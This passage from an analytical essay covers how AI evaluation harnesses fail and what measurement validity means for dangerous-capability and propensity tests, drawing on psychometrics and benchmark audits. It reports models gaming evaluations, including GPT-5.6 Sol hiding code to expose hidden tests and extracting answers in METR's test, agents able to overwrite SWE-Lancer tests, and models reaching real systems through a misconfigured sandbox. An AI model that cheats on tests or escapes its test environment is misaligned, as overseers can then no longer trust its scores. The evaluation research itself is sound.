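The direction of an error matters more in a danger test than on a leaderboard. *Position* (2026), an account of building a harness for machine-learning research tasks, describes a mismatch between two programs that caused every script failure to be recorded as a success. Ordinary software tests missed it. In a danger test, an error like this would raise a false alarm, which the developer would have a strong motive to investigate. Recording a success as a failure is more worrying because it gives the developer the result it was hoping for.

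Crashes, timeouts and broken tools mostly produce false failures. On HAL, one general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger τ-bench's scorer. Liu found that the scorer had graded only 51% of the agent's attempts and that HAL had recorded the rest as failures. Grading every attempt raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks Liu compared. Most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

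*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that HAL's own team searched its logs for faults, found a τ-bench agent whose worked examples included actual test tasks, and removed that agent from the analysis. The ungraded attempts remained until Liu reported them. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error within five weeks and marked the affected scores as a lower bound, but they have not changed the scores.

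Infrastructure failures are also common on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that crashes, setup timeouts and similar problems accounted for roughly 27% of trials. The paper excludes these trials from its analysis of agent failures, which is better than counting them against the model.

However, some attempts that crash would have failed anyway. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reported that up to 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were failing because of errors in the company's computing cluster. Anthropic then ran the same model with different memory and processor limits. Tripling these limits reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but did not clearly change the score, because most of the crashed attempts would not have succeeded even without the crash. Terminal-Bench's maintainers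 later used Anthropic's method to reset the limits, and reported fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0 than in 3.0.

The closest evidence to the 4-of-40 case comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The institute studied 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn. The institute warns that bugs can also lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. A refusal likewise lowers the pass rate, although it is not a software fault.

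A developer can at least report how much these attempts could matter. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that gives a score as a range:

lowest score = passes ÷ attempts

highest score = (passes + attempts with unknown results) ÷ attempts

Suppose that 11 of the 40 attempts in the hypothetical report, or about 27%, crashed and the harness stored them as failures. The true score could be from 4 to 15, which is still below the danger threshold of 20. If the scorer had skipped 20 attempts, roughly the proportion on HAL, the range would be 4 to 24 and the developer could no longer claim the model was under the threshold. The developer only has to go through the log and separate attempts that failed from attempts that were never properly tested to calculate the range.

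The same problem affects propensity tests. If the container breaks before the model finds another user's password, the log will show no misuse of the password, and a scorer that doesn't check for the failure will count the run as good behaviour.

### Isolation that existed only in the specification

The test matrix for the 4-of-40 harness included an attempt to connect to an outside address, which should fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why this test is worth running. Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, knew that a misconfiguration had left access on. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that models had reached real systems outside the test in six of them, across three incidents.

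Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and at the time the company was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Its account of the isolation is nevertheless clear. The prompt stated the requirement, but a prompt cannot block network access, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

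Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), mentions another incident, in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the open connection was consistent with the specification. An outside reviewer would need the specification to tell the two incidents apart, because the network settings could look identical.

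A score from a run with unplanned internet access is not a result of the specified test. The model might score higher because it can look up solutions, or lower because it spends its time searching in the wrong place.

### A harness that passes every check

Suppose the 4-of-40 harness passes all of these checks: the scorer judges every known answer correctly, a replay of the 40 attempts again produces 4 successes, no attempt crashed and the network was closed. The regulator could then be fairly confident that this model scores 4 on the specified test, though there could still be faults that nobody had thought to look for.

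As with the limit of 30 messages, the regulator would still not know whether the developer had specified the right test. A harness with the strictest resource limits and one with no limits could both pass every check, yet in Anthropic's experiment the score was 6 percentage points higher without limits. Most of that gain came after the allowance had tripled, when the extra memory let the model try approaches that had been impossible.

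## What it means for a test to measure something

A regulator who trusts the harness can treat 4 out of 40 as an accurate record of what happened. She still doesn't know whether the model would score about 4 if the developer ran the test again (reliability) or whether the score supports the developer's conclusion (measurement validity).

### Reliability and measurement validity

Classical test theory, a standard statistical model of test scores, treats each score as the sum of two parts:

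observed score = true score + random error

The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over many repetitions of the same test. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores across a group of test-takers that comes from differences in their true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose luck typically moves a model's score on the 40 tasks by about 2 points, which is a variance of 4. If the developer tests a group of very different models whose true scores have a variance of 36, the reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 4), or 0.9. For a group of similar models whose true scores have a variance of 1, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, even though the tasks and the code are the same. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the developer states which models it came from.

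"True score" is a misleading name, because it is only the average result on this particular test. If the 30-message limit is too low, the model might score 3, 4 or 5 every time, and this highly repeatable result would still be misleading.

Graders can also be reliable without being informative. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a single-author preprint, discusses tests like τ-bench that simulate the customer. It cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Graders could agree perfectly about these conversations even if real customers would never talk that way.

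The usual definition of measurement validity comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly. In the wording that *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes, validity is how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" that a proposed use of the test requires. By this definition, validity is a matter of degree, and nobody can assess it until the developer has stated an interpretation of the scores.

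### Cronbach and Meehl on constructs

Psychologists developed much of this theory because they often test for properties they cannot observe. Between 1950 and 1954 a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what research a publisher should do before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

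An employer who gives job applicants a test with wooden blocks wants to know whether the score predicts good work, and he can check this by comparing scores with later performance. A psychologist who interprets a score as a measure of anxiety has no such outcome to compare it with, because anxiety is not a single behaviour. Anxiety is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

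Their solution was to test a construct through its nomological network, a set of laws that link constructs to each other, constructs to observable things, and observable things to each other. At least some of the laws must involve something observable, or no evidence could count against the construct.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with other signs of anxiety. In the imagined follow-up studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They are almost unrelated to social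 class and career aims, which counts against academic ambition. The results fit the anxiety interpretation, although Cronbach and Meehl stress that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct.

A network for cyberattack capability might predict that a model with more of this capability would solve harder tasks, make better use of extra time and find weaknesses in software it hadn't seen before. The developer who reports only a score of 4 out of 40 hasn't tested any of these predictions.

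### Whether validity belongs to the test or to the interpretation

By the 1990s many textbooks listed content, criterion and construct validity as three separate types, and test publishers could choose whichever was easiest to show. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick objected to this and described validity as one overall judgement about what the scores mean and whether they justify the actions people take because of them. That judgement draws on evidence about the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing.

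Messick does not require any one kind of evidence. If a study of real outcomes is impossible, for example because the sample would be too small, the other evidence has to be stronger. This matters for dangerous capabilities, since a developer can't let its model attack real companies to measure how often it succeeds.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives a procedure for making the judgement. The person who proposes an interpretation writes it out as an argument, with every inference and assumption needed to get from the test-taker's responses to the final use of the score. Validation then means checking that the argument is coherent and complete and that each assumption is plausible. The chain from the log to the claim about attackers, with its assumptions about elicitation, tasks and threshold, is such an argument. Kane's argument starts from the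 responses, so it would also include the harness's scoring of them. A developer who followed Kane would include the software claim in the validity argument, but would still need software tests to support it.

Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, and Kane all treat validity as a property of how a test's results are interpreted. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

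Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has collected evidence for it.

One argument for requiring that the measured attribute cause the test results is that correlation is too weak a requirement. The loudness of thunder correlates closely with the intensity of the lightning because both depend on the strike's strength and distance. A microphone can therefore help predict the lightning's intensity, but it measures only sound. Almost everything in social science correlates at least slightly with everything else, so if correlation were enough, almost every test would be slightly valid for every purpose.

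The disagreement affects what a developer has to show. Suppose a model is good at attacking websites but bad at cracking passwords, and that across many models these skills are unrelated. There may be no single attribute of "cyberattack capability" for a total score out of 40 to measure. The test would then be invalid as a measure of that attribute under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, even if the score predicted how much damage an attacker could do. Kane would let the developer drop the claim about the attribute and argue directly that the score predicts damage.

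The threshold is another example. If the developer should have set it at 3 instead of 20, the argument Kane requires fails, because the use of the score depends on the threshold. The test could still be valid on Borsboom and colleagues' definition, so a regulator who read "valid" in their sense would have to examine the threshold separately.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek accepts that validity concerns interpretations but wants a similar separation. Cizek argues that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. The two also need different evidence. Whether a score of 4 out of 40 indicates weak hacking skills is an empirical question, while the decision to release the model also depends on how much risk the public should bear.

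For a safety submission, attaching validity to the interpretation is more practical, because a regulator has to accept or reject a particular claim about a particular model. Borsboom and colleagues' condition is still a good test of that claim. The developer should be able to say what about the model would make its score rise. AI developers can also investigate causes in ways psychologists can't. For example, they could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data included material on network attacks, and compare the scores.

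### Evidence for the 4-of-40 score

Content evidence shows that the tasks are a fair sample of the domain the developer wants to discuss. Cronbach and Meehl describe the method as defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. The developer might list the stages of a network attack, such as finding a target, getting in, gaining higher privileges and avoiding detection, then count the tasks for each. If 28 of the 40 tasks were decoding puzzles and none involved avoiding detection, the content evidence would be poor.

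Gaps like this occur in published benchmarks. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. Among the questions relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with the outcome that matters. It is concurrent if the researcher measures both at about the same time and predictive if the outcome comes later. For the 4-of-40 test, the developer could give the 40 tasks to security professionals and models, then have each try to break into a realistic practice network. If high scorers got in and low scorers didn't, the score would be a useful predictor.

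The criterion a test is checked against may itself be a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe researchers who check a test of rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist rates a relaxed patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Similarly, a practice network with no one defending it would be a weak substitute for a company with a security team.

Convergent evidence comes from a different kind of test for the same construct. The developer might have experts interview each model about how it would attack a described network and grade its plans. If the models that made good plans also found the most flags, the two methods would support each other.

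Discriminant evidence shows that the score is not measuring something else. Suppose that, across 30 models, flag scores correlated at 0.9 with the experts' grades but also at 0.9 with scores on a school mathematics test. The agreement with the experts would be much weaker evidence of validity, since the flag scores and the grades might both mostly reflect each model's general capability.

Cronbach and Meehl use such correlations to set rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects what the test is meant to measure. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. The developer could do the same calculation for the 40 tasks and a test of whether models can follow formatting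 instructions.

### What the score leaves out and what it lets in

Messick divides the main threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test omits important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores.

The 40 tasks would underrepresent cyberattack capability if every one took place on a single machine. A real attacker may have to move through a large network and keep track of a plan for days. A model could be good at this and bad at capture-the-flag puzzles, in which case a score of 4 out of 40 would make it look safer than it is.

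Irrelevant influences can make a test too hard or too easy. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a history or science test written in such difficult language that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. A model has the same problem if it finds the flag but loses the point because of a stray space. Irrelevant easiness occurs when some test-takers already know the material. If someone has published solutions to the 40 tasks and the model saw them in training, it could recall the flags without being able to attack anything.

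*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses a likely case of irrelevant easiness in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models performed significantly worse when other researchers tested them on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some models had been trained on the original problems.

When a test is used to argue that a model lacks a capability, difficulty unrelated to that capability is the greater worry, just as marking successes as failures is worse than marking failures as successes.

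Deciding what is irrelevant to a test is sometimes hard. Messick points out that communication skill may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the construct in a test of broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a refusal lowers the score for an irrelevant reason if the claim is that the model lacks the skill to attack a network, but it is part of what the developer wants to measure if the claim is that customers cannot get the released model to help with an attack. A log of refusals could therefore support the second claim but provide almost no evidence about the first.

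Reading the log is one of the best ways to find out what influenced a score. For this reason, Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test. If students who fail a mathematics test keep misreading the questions, their low scores may not mean that they are bad at mathematics.

### How AI researchers adopted these ideas

Researchers studying algorithmic fairness were among the first to apply measurement theory to AI. Caban credits a 2021 paper by Jacobs and Wallach with showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than what their users say they measure.

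Salaudeen and colleagues extend the approach to AI evaluation in general. They first ask whether a claim concerns a criterion, which is directly measurable, or a construct. They then ask whether the evaluator measured that same thing and whether the inference depends on an intermediate construct. The answers determine which evidence matters most, and a wider gap between measurement and claim requires stronger evidence.

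Applied to the 4-of-40 score, the framework separates claims that a developer might otherwise run together:

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The model would solve about 10% of new tasks of this kind. | The criterion the developer measured | Content, and whether results hold in other settings |
| The model would fail a professional hacking exam. | A different criterion | Content, other settings, and a study comparing task scores with exam results |
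| The model lacks cyberattack capability. | A construct | All the above that apply, plus convergent and discriminant evidence and a theory of how the skills fit together |

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as their main example. A high score can reasonably support the claim that a system answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but the claim that it has general reasoning abilities needs far more evidence. They acknowledge that their ratings of each claim are subjective, but the framework lets a regulator accept a narrow claim from an imperfect test without accepting the broad one. It also differs from Messick's account in keeping the kinds of validity separate, so a test can be useful for prediction even if nobody agrees on what construct it measures.

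Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers provide such evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that appeared to involve benchmarks of language models. A language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 from the remaining 522. The reviewers then recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

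| What the benchmark paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

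Of the definitions that papers gave, the reviewers judged 47.8% to be contested, so only about two in five papers had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the researchers took all their items from easily obtained datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some.

The evidence of validity in the 53.4% of papers that presented it was not necessarily good, because the reviewers counted papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. The review also depends on judgement. Two reviewers separately read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the shortage of statistical tests is too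 large to be explained by disagreement between reviewers.

The sample consists of conference papers, most of them academic. Bean and colleagues note that it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include many of the tests in safety submissions. Those tests could be better or worse than those in the sample.

### Whether human constructs fit language models

Cronbach and Meehl defined constructs as attributes of people, and most of the evidence behind psychological tests comes from people. A critic can object that a test score means something about a person only because certain abilities tend to be correlated in people. If those abilities aren't correlated in language models, the same score may mean something else.

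Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A student who solves the problems could usually manage larger numbers too, given time, but they warn that a language model's success on AIME would not predict its performance on larger numbers. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answer, whereas examiners have little reason to test a student on several wordings of the same question.

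The objection applies to the threshold of 20, which comes from the scores of human apprentices. An apprentice who can solve 20 of the tasks probably also has skills the tasks don't cover, such as noticing that an administrator has become suspicious. A model that scores 20 may lack those skills. More worryingly, a model that scores 4 may have a dangerous skill that no person with such a low score would have.

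Messick applies the principles of validity to any consistent behaviour that someone can observe and summarise, including the attributes of objects and institutions. On this view, researchers can use the methods of measurement theory without the human constructs.

Salaudeen and colleagues' framework also suggests making a narrower claim. A developer who says only that the model would fail a specified hacking exam can test this directly, without a theory of machine intelligence. This is the safest reply at present, but it gives the regulator less than she wants, because she is concerned about attacks that nobody has specified in advance.

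The more ambitious reply is to build a nomological network for AI systems from their own test results. Salaudeen and colleagues say such a network is vital but still missing. They also warn that the standard breakdown of human intelligence may not apply to machines. Researchers have begun to look for underlying dimensions with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. But many models share training data and methods, so 30 models may provide much less independent evidence than 30 people.

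Borrowed constructs could still be a reasonable place to start. Cronbach and Meehl note that the idea of temperature began with objects feeling hot or cold. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with touch, and later preferred them to touch because their readings were more regular and fitted a better theory. Human ideas of hacking skill might likewise serve as a temporary guide, provided that researchers drop them when models' results don't fit.

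### Best performance and typical behaviour

Capability claims are about best performance and propensity claims about typical behaviour. Both may rely on the same harness, but they need different evidence.

When a test measures capability, one genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but one failure shows very little. The hypothetical developer ran each task only once. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will probably fail a single run, but its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked can keep trying. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed that the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

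Evidence for a capability claim should therefore come from many attempts, with as much help as a real attacker could give, excluding help that would raise only the test score. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychologist Gulliksen's distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork and coaching that improves only test scores. If the second kind raises scores, the test is a poor measure of ability. Likewise, better tools that help a model both find flags and break into realistic networks reveal capability, but training it to guess where puzzle designers hide flags would raise its score without making it a better attacker.

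A propensity test measures how often a model does something under ordinary conditions, so coaching the model would bias the result. In the server maintenance test, a prompt that urged the model to finish the job by any available means might make it more likely to use another person's password. The test would then measure the effect of that prompt rather than the model's usual behaviour.

Cronbach and Meehl warn that if a passing influence can change scores widely, the results can reflect a person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. They mention experiments that compare people's answers to a personality test when told to "tell the truth" and when told to "make yourself look good to an employer". A developer could vary the instructions given to a model in the same way, although a model that can detect that it is being tested is a further problem.

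A propensity claim also needs enough runs to estimate a rate. If the model leaves the password alone in all 40 runs of the maintenance test, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. A company that gave the model 10,000 such jobs could see about 700 misuses. More runs of the same scenario would narrow the range for server maintenance, but the developer would have to test other jobs, with other temptations, before claiming anything about how the model behaves in general.

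## Errors that could belong to either claim

The two made-up failures of the 4-of-40 test were easy to classify because the specification was short and clear. Published benchmarks often have several documents describing the same task, or none, which makes it harder to tell whether the code or the test is wrong.

Comparing the harness with its written specification settles many cases. A departure from the specification is a verification error, but if the harness follows the specification and the scores are still misleading, the error is one of measurement validity.

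*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear validity error in CVE-Bench, a set of tasks in which AI agents attack web applications with real weaknesses. In one type of attack, the agent sends a query that makes the database pause if some condition is true, then uses the delay to infer whether it is. The scorer recorded a success if the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. The code applied the scoring rule correctly, but the rule was bad and inflated performance by 32.5%.

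*Benchmarks as Software* describes a fault that looks like a verification error. In several tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, the harness called an auxiliary grading service under the wrong condition and so rejected correct reference solutions.

### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench, the customer service benchmark behind Chen's harness, is harder to classify. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score an attempt with a formula that multiplies two results, each 0 or 1, for the final database and the text of the replies, so the agent passes only if both are correct.

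Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The database should then stay unchanged, and the task may not require the agent to say anything specific. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that ended every conversation immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

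Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, because companies need agents that work every time. Most agents' results fall quickly as k rises, but the idle agent stays at 38% for any k because it gets the same result on a task every time.

Under the working rule, this is a validity error, because the scorer applied the formula correctly. Yao and colleagues had warned that a pass might be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. Their example was an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids.

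The rule is harder to apply in that example because the policy, which requires confirmation, is also a written document. A reviewer who counts the policy as part of the specification could call this a verification error, because the scorer fails to enforce a written requirement. A reviewer who looks only at the formula would call it a validity error. The second reading is better here, since the policy governs the agent's behaviour and not the scorer's checks. The developer could have prevented the dispute by stating which document the scorer has to implement.

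Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers always report how a trivial agent scores. Only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed did so. The check takes little effort, and it can uncover a validity error even though it resembles an ordinary software test. In the server maintenance test, for instance, an idle agent would have a perfect record of never using another person's password.

### Outcome validity and task validity

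Zhu and colleagues instead divide the problem into outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the harness records a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity fails when the scorer accepts bad work or rejects good work, and task validity fails when the task has a shortcut or is impossible.

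These conditions fill the gap between the code and the construct, as the 4-of-40 test shows:

| Question | Name | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the specified scoring rule? | Verification | The code checks only the first of three submissions. |
| Does a pass mean that the model did the task? | Outcome validity | The rule accepts any text in the format of a flag. |
| Does doing the task require the target ability, and is that ability enough? | Task validity | The flag is in a file that the model can open without attacking anything. |
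| Is that ability the one in the safety claim? | Construct and content evidence | Every task uses one machine, but the claim is about company networks. |

The errors in the middle rows belong partly to the software claim and partly to the measurement claim. SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password. The agent could replace the tests with ones that always passed and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a failure of task validity because the agent did not need to be able to program. If SWE-Lancer's specification required the tests to be out of the agent's reach, the flaw was also a verification error. Many of the items on their checklist for task validity are routine software checks, such as clearing old data between tasks and detecting when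 an outside service has stopped responding.

Even with these definitions, the idle agent is hard to classify. Zhu and colleagues use it in their introduction as an example of poor task validity, since the agent passes without knowing any airline rules, but they list the same fault only under outcome validity in their detailed assessment. The fault is one of task validity if the task was to leave the ticket alone, because the agent did that without the target ability. It is one of outcome validity if the task was to tell the customer that she could not have a refund, because the agent passed without doing so. The second description of the task seems more accurate, because a customer who gets no reply has not been served.

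Zhu and colleagues found outcome-validity flaws in seven of the ten benchmarks and task-validity flaws in seven.

### Tests that rejected correct solutions

SWE-bench gives a model the description of a bug in an open-source Python project and asks for a fix. The model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The remaining 500 problems became SWE-bench Verified.

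OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4%). That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models often failed. The 82 are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, which is a minimum because the rest were not audited.

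In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a model that fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

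The working rule gives two answers here. If the tests are the specification, the harness followed it and the error is one of validity. If the description is the specification, the test script departs from it and the error is one of verification. More accurately, the specification contradicts itself. A reviewer can find the contradiction by comparing the two documents, without any theory of programming ability, but someone who knows the task's purpose has to decide which document to change.

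Zhu and colleagues' terms work better for this case. A model that fixes the bug but fails the test has done the task without getting a pass, which is a failure of outcome validity. The opposite error also occurs in the benchmark, since Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could pass about 5% of the Verified tasks without fixing the bug.

OpenAI's audit also found a problem with task validity. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Its fix worked and the scorer correctly passed it, but the model had relied partly on memory. Comparing the harness with its specification would not have revealed that reliance.

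OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a test estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on one scoring decision. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this horizon is the time a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can run.

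METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent loop, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

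| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard method was already in place, so 11.3 hours is the result of the specified test. Yet METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it has not shown. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Choosing among these methods is a question of validity under the working rule, because a program could carry out any of them correctly.

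The cheating itself is harder to classify. If the specification required the tests to be hidden from the model, and the model found a way to see them, the test environment departed from the specification. That is a verification error, even if the scorer later marks the attempt as a failure. But if the model used a forbidden strategy that the environment was never meant to block, the harness worked as specified. Any cheating that METR fails to detect also produces a verification error, because the harness records a success where the rule requires a failure.

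METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. Neither came from checking the harness. If a safety submission had reported only the 11.3-hour estimate, the regulator would not have known that a different scoring rule raised it more than twentyfold.

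### The Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults on a much larger scale. Its Auto Benchmark Audit uses an AI agent to read each task's instructions, files, tests and settings. The agent judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, could reliably produce a solution that the tests would accept. A task that is hard but clear counts as having no issue. Major issues are those that no amount of expertise could overcome, such as missing or contradictory information.

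The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share of tasks with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

Wang and colleagues sort the issues by where they occur:

- **Instructions:** the prompt says to sort some records, but the test accepts only one order, which the prompt does not mention.
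- **Environment:** the prompt tells the agent to inspect the project's history with a program called Git, but Git is not installed.
- **Evaluation:** the test rejects a correct program because its output lacks a blank line at the end.

These categories do not match the two claims. In each example, as in SWE-bench Verified, two parts of the test conflict, and the working rule cannot be applied until someone decides which part states the requirement.

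The auditor also makes mistakes. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major issues, and at least partly confirmed 91%. The sample came from 12 frontier benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence of the auditor's accuracy on the safety benchmarks. The auditor found major issues in 115 of 116 tasks in one safety benchmark and in only 6 of 200 in another. The 42.2% figure is therefore a reason to inspect a particular safety benchmark rather than an estimate of how flawed it is.

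Removing the tasks with issues changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This suggests the faults mostly made models look weaker than they were. Another possible explanation is that an auditor that reads records of failed attempts is more likely to find fault with tasks that models fail. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test against this explanation.

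For the 4-of-40 test, the effect of such faults would also depend on how the developer set the threshold. If the apprentices had done the same faulty tasks and the same scorer had marked their work, their score of 20 would also be too low. If an expert had marked their work by hand and accepted correct answers that the scorer rejects, only the model's score would be too low, so the model would seem further below the threshold than it was.

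### Does the distinction only reflect what someone wrote down?

A critic could argue that the working rule classifies errors by what the developers wrote down and not by what went wrong. Suppose that Yao and colleagues had added one sentence to τ-bench's specification: "An agent that does not reply to the customer fails." The idle agent's passes would then be verification errors, even though the code, the tasks and the agent were unchanged. And a developer who wrote no specification could never make a verification error. Working without a separate specification is close to common practice. Chen observes that AI researchers treat a benchmark's scoring code as "definitional", meaning that the code defines success and so nobody tests it.

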